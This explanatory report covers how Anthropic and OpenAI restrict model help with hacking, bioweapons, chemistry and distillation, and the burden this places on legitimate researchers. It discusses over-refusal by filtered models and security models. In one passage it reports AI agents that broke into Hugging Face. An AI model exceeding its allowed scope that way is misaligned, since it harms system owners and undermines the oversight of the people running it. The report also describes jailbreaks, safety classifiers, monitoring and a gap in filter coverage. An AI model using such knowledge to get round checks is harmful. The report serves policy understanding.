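# Restricting AI Help in Cybersecurity, Biology, Chemistry and Model Distillation: Reasons and Costs for Legitimate Research

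## How and why AI developers limit help in dangerous fields

Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude answer questions, write programs and, increasingly, carry out long technical jobs on their own. Their developers restrict help in a few fields where misuse could do great harm, mainly breaking into computer systems and making biological or chemical weapons. They also try to stop rivals from training models on their models' answers. In 2026, as models became more capable, developers broadened these restrictions, which began to hinder legitimate work by security staff looking for holes in their own software, biologists designing medicines, toxicologists and AI researchers.

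### Dual-use work

Much of the knowledge in these fields is dual-use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives an example from security, the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might type it to repair the flaws before anyone else notices them, but so could someone who has obtained another company's code and wants to break into its systems.

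Gene therapists use the simple adeno-associated virus to carry treatments into a patient's cells, and they alter its outer shell to make it a better carrier. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described a test in which models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of that shell. Anthropic's most capable models beat AI systems built specifically for work on proteins, although they had not been trained for the task. This skill is promising for gene therapy, but Anthropic worries that it could also help somebody design a dangerous virus.

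In chemistry, pesticide manufacturers have to find out how poisonous new compounds are to people, because many insecticides act on the nervous system. Manufacturers drop the most poisonous compounds, but a poisoner could use the same toxicity ranking to choose them.

In each case the request describes a task but not the reason for it. Honest people seldom give their reasons, and a stated reason is easy to invent. Technical work also tends to arrive in pieces, such as a file to check or a table to sort, and most of the pieces look ordinary whatever the whole is for. OpenAI concedes that because of this ambiguity, restrictions meant to prevent harm have "historically created friction for good-faith work".

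### Uplift

Developers try to limit uplift, the help a model gives a malicious person beyond what they could get from other sources, usually search engines. Blocking everything a criminal might find useful would mean blocking most of science. When Anthropic announced its safeguards against weapons misuse in May 2025, it gave the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin as an example of commonly available information that the safeguards were not meant to withhold. They were meant to prevent extended help through a whole weapons project, where a model might add something a person would otherwise lack.

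Developers decide what to restrict partly by weighing the burden on legitimate users against the protection gained. Refusing to give a fact found in standard textbooks burdens students and working chemists but hardly slows down a poisoner. Withholding an answer from a new model also protects very little if an older, publicly available model gives much the same answer.

Whether a model's help counts as uplift therefore depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's published rules for severe risks, compares it with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses as its example a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing a year keeps the baseline from rising with each release. If developers compared new models only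 with their rivals' current ones, each would find a small difference, and help that would have caused alarm in 2021 would soon count as no uplift. However, a fixed year may also lead a developer to restrict help that anyone can now get from a competitor.

Anthropic does allow the comparison with rivals, which it calls marginal risk. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report that contains it.

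Uplift is harder to measure than to define, so developers base some restrictions on dangers they cannot rule out but have not demonstrated. Explaining its February 2026 policy rewrite, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials would provide better evidence, but more powerful models are out by the time a trial ends. Anthropic has applied the safeguards anyway. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has done the same, treating models as past a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

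### Where a restriction can act

A developer can first limit help when choosing the training data, by leaving out hazardous material. A prompt cannot easily draw out knowledge that the model never acquired, and the protection remains if somebody copies the model. But the filtering affects every user, including trusted experts, and a model that reasons well may work out some of what is missing or look it up.

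The developer can also train the model to refuse. OpenAI does this for clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal passwords and other credentials. Refusal training works well in blatant cases and allows partial answers, so a model can explain how a type of attack works without carrying one out. But it works poorly when a request could be either malicious or legitimate, and it is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

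For that reason, developers add filters, called safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and can block them. Anthropic trained its weapons filters on artificial examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. In a design published on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the filter updates its score while the model is still writing, so it doesn't have to wait for the full answer. When someone finds a new jailbreak, the developer can retrain the filter without changing the main model.

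When a filter blocks a request, the user may get a refusal or an answer from a less capable model, which is called fallback. Fable 5's filters use fallback, sending blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The uplift argument supports this approach as long as the weaker model's answer adds little to what an attacker already has.

Filters block some harmless requests, called false positives, and let some harmful ones through. A developer can reduce false positives only by improving the filter or by letting more harmful requests through. Many developers set a safety margin, meaning they deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. These deliberate blocks account for much of the burden on legitimate research.

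A filter also protects only the traffic that passes through it. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report that for eleven months its biological filters did not cover exchanges with its contractors.

Developers can also store conversations and review them later with slower, more thorough systems than a live filter can use. Anthropic has outlined a two-stage version, in which a cheap model scans everything and a stronger one examines whatever looks suspicious. This kind of review can detect an attack spread over many innocent-looking requests. The developer can then close the account or tighten a filter, but the user already has the answers. Storing conversations also reduces customers' privacy. For its most capable tier, which it calls Mythos-class models, Anthropic requires all traffic,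 including that of business customers, to be stored for 30 days. It has promised to log every case in which a person looks at the data, and not to train new models on it.

Finally, developers can offer verified access, a programme that loosens restrictions for people or organisations whose identity and purpose they have checked. OpenAI opened such a programme for security work in February 2026, and Anthropic has described judging applicants on their general trustworthiness and the benefit of what they want to do. Of all the measures, this one gives developers the most information beyond the wording of a request. But it takes time, and it probably suits a hospital or a large security firm better than a student or a freelancer with no institution to vouch for them. A real professional position also doesn't guarantee that someone will use the model safely. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic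 says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported the company's statement that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development".

Developers combine measures because each fails in a different way. Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that neither restricting knowledge nor vetting users is enough alone.

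### Why distillation is different

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. By learning to imitate those outputs, the weaker model gains some of the stronger model's ability.

Developers often list distillation beside hacking and weapons, as Anthropic did at the launch of Fable 5, but the risk in distillation comes from someone systematically asking a very large number of questions, collecting the answers and building something from them. Each request is harmless on its own and may be a school geometry problem or a routine piece of programming. Anthropic says it fears that near-frontier abilities will spread through models released without appropriate safeguards, and it points to developers in authoritarian countries. Traffic review and account checks are better suited to detecting distillation than a filter that judges one request at a time, because a single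 request reveals little.

The motive for restricting distillation is also more mixed. A developer that turns away a virologist loses business, which is some reason to believe that it takes the danger seriously. But stopping a competitor from copying its product protects its business, so it would want to do that even if the product were harmless. The safety argument can still be right, but it depends on how dangerous the copied model is. Anthropic accepted this in 2024 when it dropped a commitment to guard its less protected models against distillation, reasoning that those models had not reached potentially harmful levels of ability.

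### What commits developers to restrict

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy committed the company to applying stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASL), if its models reached certain levels of ability. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards, which combine filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons work with more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at preventing theft of the model. Anthropic applied these safeguards as a precaution, although it had not established that Opus 4 needed them.

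The policy has since changed considerably. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as current. The company no longer writes fixed lists of controls for future levels, but it promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. Models at either level must have adequate safeguards before release, and those at Critical must also have them during development.

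| Framework and threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, known types of weapon | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a first science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential |
| Anthropic, new types of weapon | Stand in for the scarce, world-leading experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
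| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats |
| OpenAI, High, cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and execute new kinds of attack from a general goal |

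Chemistry appears in the titles but gets less attention than biology. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the results as its indicator for the whole category. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, so this table does not explain its restrictions on security work. Neither company has a threshold for distillation. Anthropic commits to keeping its filters robust, but its policy sets no limit on how many harmless requests they may block.

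OpenAI had rated the cybersecurity risk of its earlier models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, it rated a model Critical for the first time. OpenAI was already revising the framework that sets these levels, as Constantin (2026) had reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

These frameworks began as voluntary promises, and Anthropic still describes its own as voluntary, but laws now require parts of them. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the European Union, developers can use a code of practice to show that they meet similar duties under the AI Act. OpenAI responded to both in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion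 in damage from a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the one in its Preparedness Framework, which defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Yet the new framework's middle risk tier for biology repeats the company's High threshold almost word for word. The law requires developers to have a method and publish it, but neither SB 53 nor the European code lists the questions that a model must refuse, and developers still decide how wide to make the safety margin.

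## Cyber models released only to vetted defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. The model's ability to break into software grew out of its ability to write software, because a model that understands a large program well enough to improve it can also find its security flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it surpassed all but the most skilled people at finding flaws and writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break into or disrupt a system. Anthropic expected this ability to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using it safely. In the meantime it wanted the organisations behind the most widely used software to use the model to find and fix flaws.

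Eleven partners joined Project Glasswing at the start, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, the model would cost $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Another $4 million went to groups that secure open-source software.

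On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access. Anthropic wrote at the time that it knew of no developer, itself included, with safeguards good enough for a general release. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public with a broad filter on security work and offered Glasswing members Mythos 5, the same model with fewer filters.

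### Evidence of hacking ability

In the weeks before the April announcement, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers had patched both before Anthropic described them. For many flaws that were still unpatched, Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes, which keep the details secret but let it prove later what it had found.

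A developer chooses its own examples, so outside tests are more informative. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported results on short puzzles that require a model to break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real intrusion combines dozens, so the institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

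The simulated network was an easier target than many real ones because nobody was defending it, it lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed at a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three in May.

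Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. The institute used prepared puzzles and simulated networks, so its results show little about how much better Mythos Preview was at finding unknown flaws in real software. The number of flaws found doesn't settle the matter either. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June, but they had also begun searching on a large scale with free credits, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same effort. CyberScoop reported that Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on the publicly available Opus 4.8, had helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

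Defenders can often repair a flaw without the exploit an attacker would need, although a working exploit proves that the flaw is real and helps a busy team decide what to fix first. If Mythos Preview's advance was mainly in exploitation, the danger grew faster than the benefit to defenders. That would support limiting exploit work to vetted users, but it would also mean that defenders without access lost less than the discovery counts suggest.

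Later models have improved at both. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Cyber, a security version of GPT-6 Astra. The model reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 166 with the same set-up. It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, classified as high severity. Mozilla knows its own code and has to fix the flaws, so its rating is good evidence that trivial bugs didn't inflate the count.

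### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its own verified access programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, as a pilot on 5 February, two months before Glasswing. It was released alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then OpenAI's most capable model for security work. Individuals who proved their identity through an automated check would face fewer blocks, and a few organisations could receive more permissive models by invitation. OpenAI expected several companies to offer comparable models soon, some of them open-weight, and wanted defenders to get its own first. It set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The first recipients included the security firms Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026).

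On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective criteria, such as identity checks, which it could increasingly automate. Freelancers can pass such checks, whereas Anthropic had picked organisations by the damage that an attack on their code could do, which favoured large ones.

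In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model trained further to refuse less security work. It could also examine compiled programs without their source code, as analysts do when they suspect a file is malicious. OpenAI reserved it for the highest tiers and began with a limited group of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers, so thousands of people could join the programme without getting access to the model.

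These cyber models are not necessarily better at hacking than the general models they are based on. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure in May, it said in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it had trained the model mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test.

In August OpenAI divided the programme, by then part of a set of security products called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red gave access to a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compared them on advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its filters and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue made almost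 no difference because Sol's training still led it to refuse. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber had completed 57.3%, and security researchers had told OpenAI about its persistent refusals. The test covered only the riskiest kind of work, so a Blue user who mostly reviews code or responds to incidents would have a much higher share of requests completed. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading developers' models.

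OpenAI then used Daybreak to release Astra, its first model with a Critical rating. Business members of Daybreak received it in early September, while paying ChatGPT users had to wait for a version with more safeguards (The Star, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra model with cyber guardrails*, 2026). On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to only a small number of approved customers because attackers could use it to make their attacks much more powerful (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026).

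Vetting users does not stop a model from going further than they intended. In August OpenAI was still investigating how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It said that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, but acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry this kind of risk as well as the risk of misuse. It advised Daybreak customers to keep such models away from sensitive systems and the open internet, and to have a second system review any action that needs special permission. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set.

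### What applicants must show and what they get

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program at first had a single level and loosened restrictions only on Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic replaced it with a three-tier version, with Mythos models included in every tier, and began moving Glasswing members to the top tier. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, the newest of these models, in November. The table compares the programme with Daybreak as of the end of that month.

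| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, and checking and ranking flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised break-in tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and research into the most severe techniques |
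| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval | GPT-6 Cyber |

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a paid plan, a government photo ID, a phone in case a live selfie is required, and a description of their security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives a target of two days for a decision. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, have a paid plan and protect their account with a physical security key before it checks their identity. According to Biometric Update, OpenAI also looks at signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Accounts secured with a key no longer accept passwords or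 the usual email recovery, so a thief cannot get in with a stolen password. However, OpenAI warns that users who lose all their keys may lose the account permanently.

Organisations apply for Daybreak by filling in a form. An outside company, Persona, then verifies that the business is real, and OpenAI decides whether it qualifies for Blue, Red or both. After approval, an administrator still has to switch on access for particular people or projects. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Red customers must also use single sign-on, and GPT-6 Cyber by default accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list.

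Anthropic asks for more evidence from red teams, groups that attack a system with the owner's permission to test it. A company's in-house team must document the company's security programme, name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. A specialist testing firm can rely on a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and supply public information about its services and recent proof of client work. All these teams must attest to background checks and company-controlled devices. Anthropic aims to decide in two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews. It reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US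 government, and applicants for that tier must list what they cannot do with Red Team Access.

Every tier keeps some restrictions. Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose, and its biology filters stay on. OpenAI forbids users from testing systems they neither own nor have explicit permission to test. Both companies bar members from passing their access on to customers without separate approval. This particularly affects small security firms, which usually work only for clients. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose own staff run the model and give the client only a finished report or repair, but it does not yet approve products that let customers query the model themselves.

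OpenAI says in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect these checks to prevent all misuse. By default, Anthropic requires approved members to let it store their conversations and watch for misuse.

### How much time defenders gain

Both companies justify selective release on the grounds that it gives defenders time. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic described Glasswing as a window for finding and fixing flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious people. Some outsiders found this persuasive from the start. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) published a post titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

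Defenders' head start is short. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, and OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating less than five months after Glasswing began. The UK institute has twice had to revise its estimate of how fast such abilities grow. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that the institute put the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. The institute could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. OpenAI's catching up did not end the head start, because OpenAI restricted its models too. A comparable model without effective restrictions would end it, and neither company can prevent another developer from releasing one.

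Repairs are slow by comparison. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* page, Patch the Planet, a project with Trail of Bits to repair 65 open-source projects, had identified 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458. Some of the issues may be false alarms, so the backlog is probably smaller than these figures suggest, but users still have to install the accepted patches. CyberScoop reported that three industry bodies, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, jointly concluded that in the near term organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them.

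Slow repairs make a head start more valuable to defenders. If a model were released to everyone at once, maintainers would have hundreds of reports to read, while attackers may need only one good flaw. But slow repairs also limit how much defenders can fix in a few months. Money and staff for patching may now improve security more than giving another company access to the strongest model. Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion and says it is shifting its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

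### Who is left out

By June roughly 200 organisations were in Glasswing, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. A repair to Linux or a web browser protects everyone who installs it, which makes this gap less damaging. A small hospital can therefore benefit without access to Mythos, but its own software, badly configured machines and old equipment would still be open to attack when the head start ended.

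Selective access also changes competition among security companies. In *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A firm with access may be able to find flaws and build products that its rivals cannot match. Axios also noted that the arrangement benefits the developers, who can keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and still sell them. The security argument can still be right, but two companies with an interest in large customers are deciding who counts as a trustworthy defender, and a rejected applicant can do little except reapply.

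Anthropic's program is now more open to independent researchers than OpenAI's, the opposite of what the companies' first announcements suggested. Anthropic began with a closed list of institutions but now lets verified individuals use its newest Mythos models for defensive work. OpenAI began by promising broad access, and in August it still described both Daybreak tiers as open to approved individuals. By late November, individuals could apply only for Blue, and OpenAI applied its standard restrictions to Blue users of its newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither company lets individuals apply for the tier meant for exploit development, although independent researchers often have to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will act on it. Access can also be unreliable. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user reported passing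 verification and then losing the tools without explanation after a day, and another reported the same problem.

Access also depends partly on where an applicant is based. Anthropic considers the applicant's legal environment, the risk that somebody could divert the model's abilities, and the risk that a government could compel the applicant to share its access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI was tightening its limits on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions. These risks are real, but applicants can't control some of them, so a competent security team may be ineligible because of its government. Foreign operators of power grids and banks have another reason to worry because the US government helps review Specialized Access, though Anthropic says it is working with the government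 to make more organisations eligible, including outside the US.

Both developers have responded to these objections partly with funding. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund, paid in credits, for organisations that help secure open-source projects. OpenAI followed in September with *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a commitment of $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support in the US and abroad. State and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can register their interest. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page also lists the new model at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost. Credits are less useful to a volunteer maintainer who has no time to read the results, so Patch the Planet has experts check findings and test patches first.

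Anthropic also shares the model's results with people who cannot use the model directly. It considers direct access the riskiest option, because a malicious user can keep steering the model towards something harmful, while someone who receives only suggested patches has much less to misuse. Since August, Enterprise customers have been able to scan their own code with a Mythos model through Claude Security, and security vendors are building Mythos into products that hospitals and utilities already use. This protects far more organisations than vetting applicants one by one could. However, it leaves small organisations dependent on vendors that Anthropic has approved, and it does little for researchers who want to test ideas that no product was designed for.

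## The filters on Claude Fable 5 at its launch in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same model with different filters. Fable 5's filters cover security, biology and chemistry, distillation, and some work on building AI models. Glasswing members got Mythos 5 without the security filters. For either model, a million tokens cost $10 as input and $50 as output. That was double what Anthropic charged for Opus 4.8, previously the best model on general sale.

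The public had a lot to gain from the release. In early testing, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to make a change throughout a program of 50 million lines. This took a day, and Anthropic says a team would have needed more than two months. Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 when no filter triggers, so the filters were the main barrier between the public and abilities that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release in April. The first release lasted three days, because a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend both models on 12 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

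### The path of a blocked request

The filters check everything the model reads, including the user's latest message, files, web search results, saved memory and material from connected services. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that text the user never typed can therefore cause a block. For example, a programmer who asks for a harmless change to a file might trigger a filter because a comment elsewhere in the file describes a security flaw.

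Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a security filter with two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity instead of its text, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The filter uses both results to decide whether to block. The second check needs more computing power, but it runs on only a small part of the traffic. Anthropic trained the filter partly on attacks by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out on its own, because it considers these the main route to large-scale abuse.

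The filter can block an answer before it starts or partway through. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 then answers in the same conversation. The user sees a notice about the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. The filter may then trigger again because the original request is still in the conversation, though editing the message often helps. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation and they choose what to do.

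Software that uses the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API) gets no fallback unless its developer has set one up. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the program receives a response that looks normal but is marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) notes that fallback can't be turned on for a whole account, so every request must include the fallback instruction, even one sent by a retry button or a secondary agent. If Opus 4.8 is overloaded, the refusal stands. When several agents share a job, only the blocked agent moves to Opus. An automated job can therefore stop halfway, or finish with part of the work done by a weaker model, and a developer who doesn't check the usage records may not notice.

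Opus 4.8 has its own filters. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* reported that without safeguards, Opus 4.8 could reproduce nearly 80% of known flaws in a set of open-source projects, and that its safeguards cut this to 1%. A security analyst without verified access may therefore be blocked a second time, by Opus 4.8, instead of getting an answer.

At launch, Anthropic did not charge for a request blocked before any output. If the block came partway through, the customer paid for the input and the text already written. Anthropic charged separately for Opus's answer, at Opus's rates. Moving a long conversation to another model normally costs at least 1.25 times the usual input price, because the new model has to process the whole conversation again, but after a fallback Anthropic charged a tenth of the usual price.

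Under these rules, customers mostly pay Opus's price when Opus answers their security questions, although they get little use out of Fable 5. This answers a complaint by Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who said in SecurityWeek's *Industry Reactions to Claude Fable 5* that customers were paying double and getting Opus's answers. By September, however, Anthropic was charging for early blocks in biology, distillation and AI development, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters. It said that false positives were rarest in these categories. A biologist whose harmless question triggers the filter now pays for both the blocked question and Opus's answer.

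### Thirty days of stored conversations

The requirement to store all traffic for 30 days affected organisations with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which Anthropic or a cloud provider deletes their data at once. Anthropic's *Covered Models* ruled out such agreements for Fable 5 on every platform, so these organisations had to accept storage or stay with older models. GitHub (2026) told users of its Copilot programming assistant that Fable 5 was the only Claude model there with this requirement. Individual subscribers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

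Anthropic uses the stored conversations to look for attacks spread over many requests, such as espionage or extortion. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that staff cannot read the conversations by default. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and they cannot alter the log of their access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

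These protections were not enough for some companies with confidentiality duties. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported on 10 June that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new terms. Microsoft was a founding partner in Glasswing and offered Fable 5 on its own cloud platform, so it was probably not acting out of general distrust of Anthropic. A company that lets another supplier hold its data may have to notify its customers and change their contracts. Banks, law firms and drug companies must also follow rules about who may see certain documents, whatever the supplier promises.

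Anthropic acknowledged the problem in September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system designed with more than 100 customers. The records can stay in the customer's own cloud account, where Anthropic's automated systems scan them, and any warnings go to the customer's staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 without storage. For everyone else, Anthropic's *API and data retention* still lists the 30-day rule for every Fable and Mythos model up to version 5.2, unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception.

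The new system suggests that Anthropic can look for patterns of misuse without holding the data itself, so some of the burden at launch was avoidable. But it relies on the customer to act on the warnings. That should work when someone has stolen a bank's passwords, and much less well when the customer is the attacker, which may be why Anthropic limits who is eligible.

### Why the filters were so broad

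In one Anthropic test, models had to turn known Firefox crashes into working exploits. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic wanted to withhold this extra ability from the public by sending security work to Opus.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, sorts models into two tiers of hacking ability. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower tier, for models that still need human input to complete large operations, but added the filters because the model had done so well in tests. The model was good at several stages of an attack, so the filters covered offensive work in general, including tasks that defenders also do. Anthropic no longer trusted a narrow list of forbidden topics in biology and sent most biology requests to Opus.

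The filters reliably detected undisguised attack work. When Anthropic set them to block without fallback, Fable 5 made no progress on the company's offensive tests. In one of these, ExploitBench, a model has to write exploits for 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but usually only after the model had done some of the work, on average after 27 of a possible 300 turns. Nobody tried to disguise the work in these tests, though a real attacker might.

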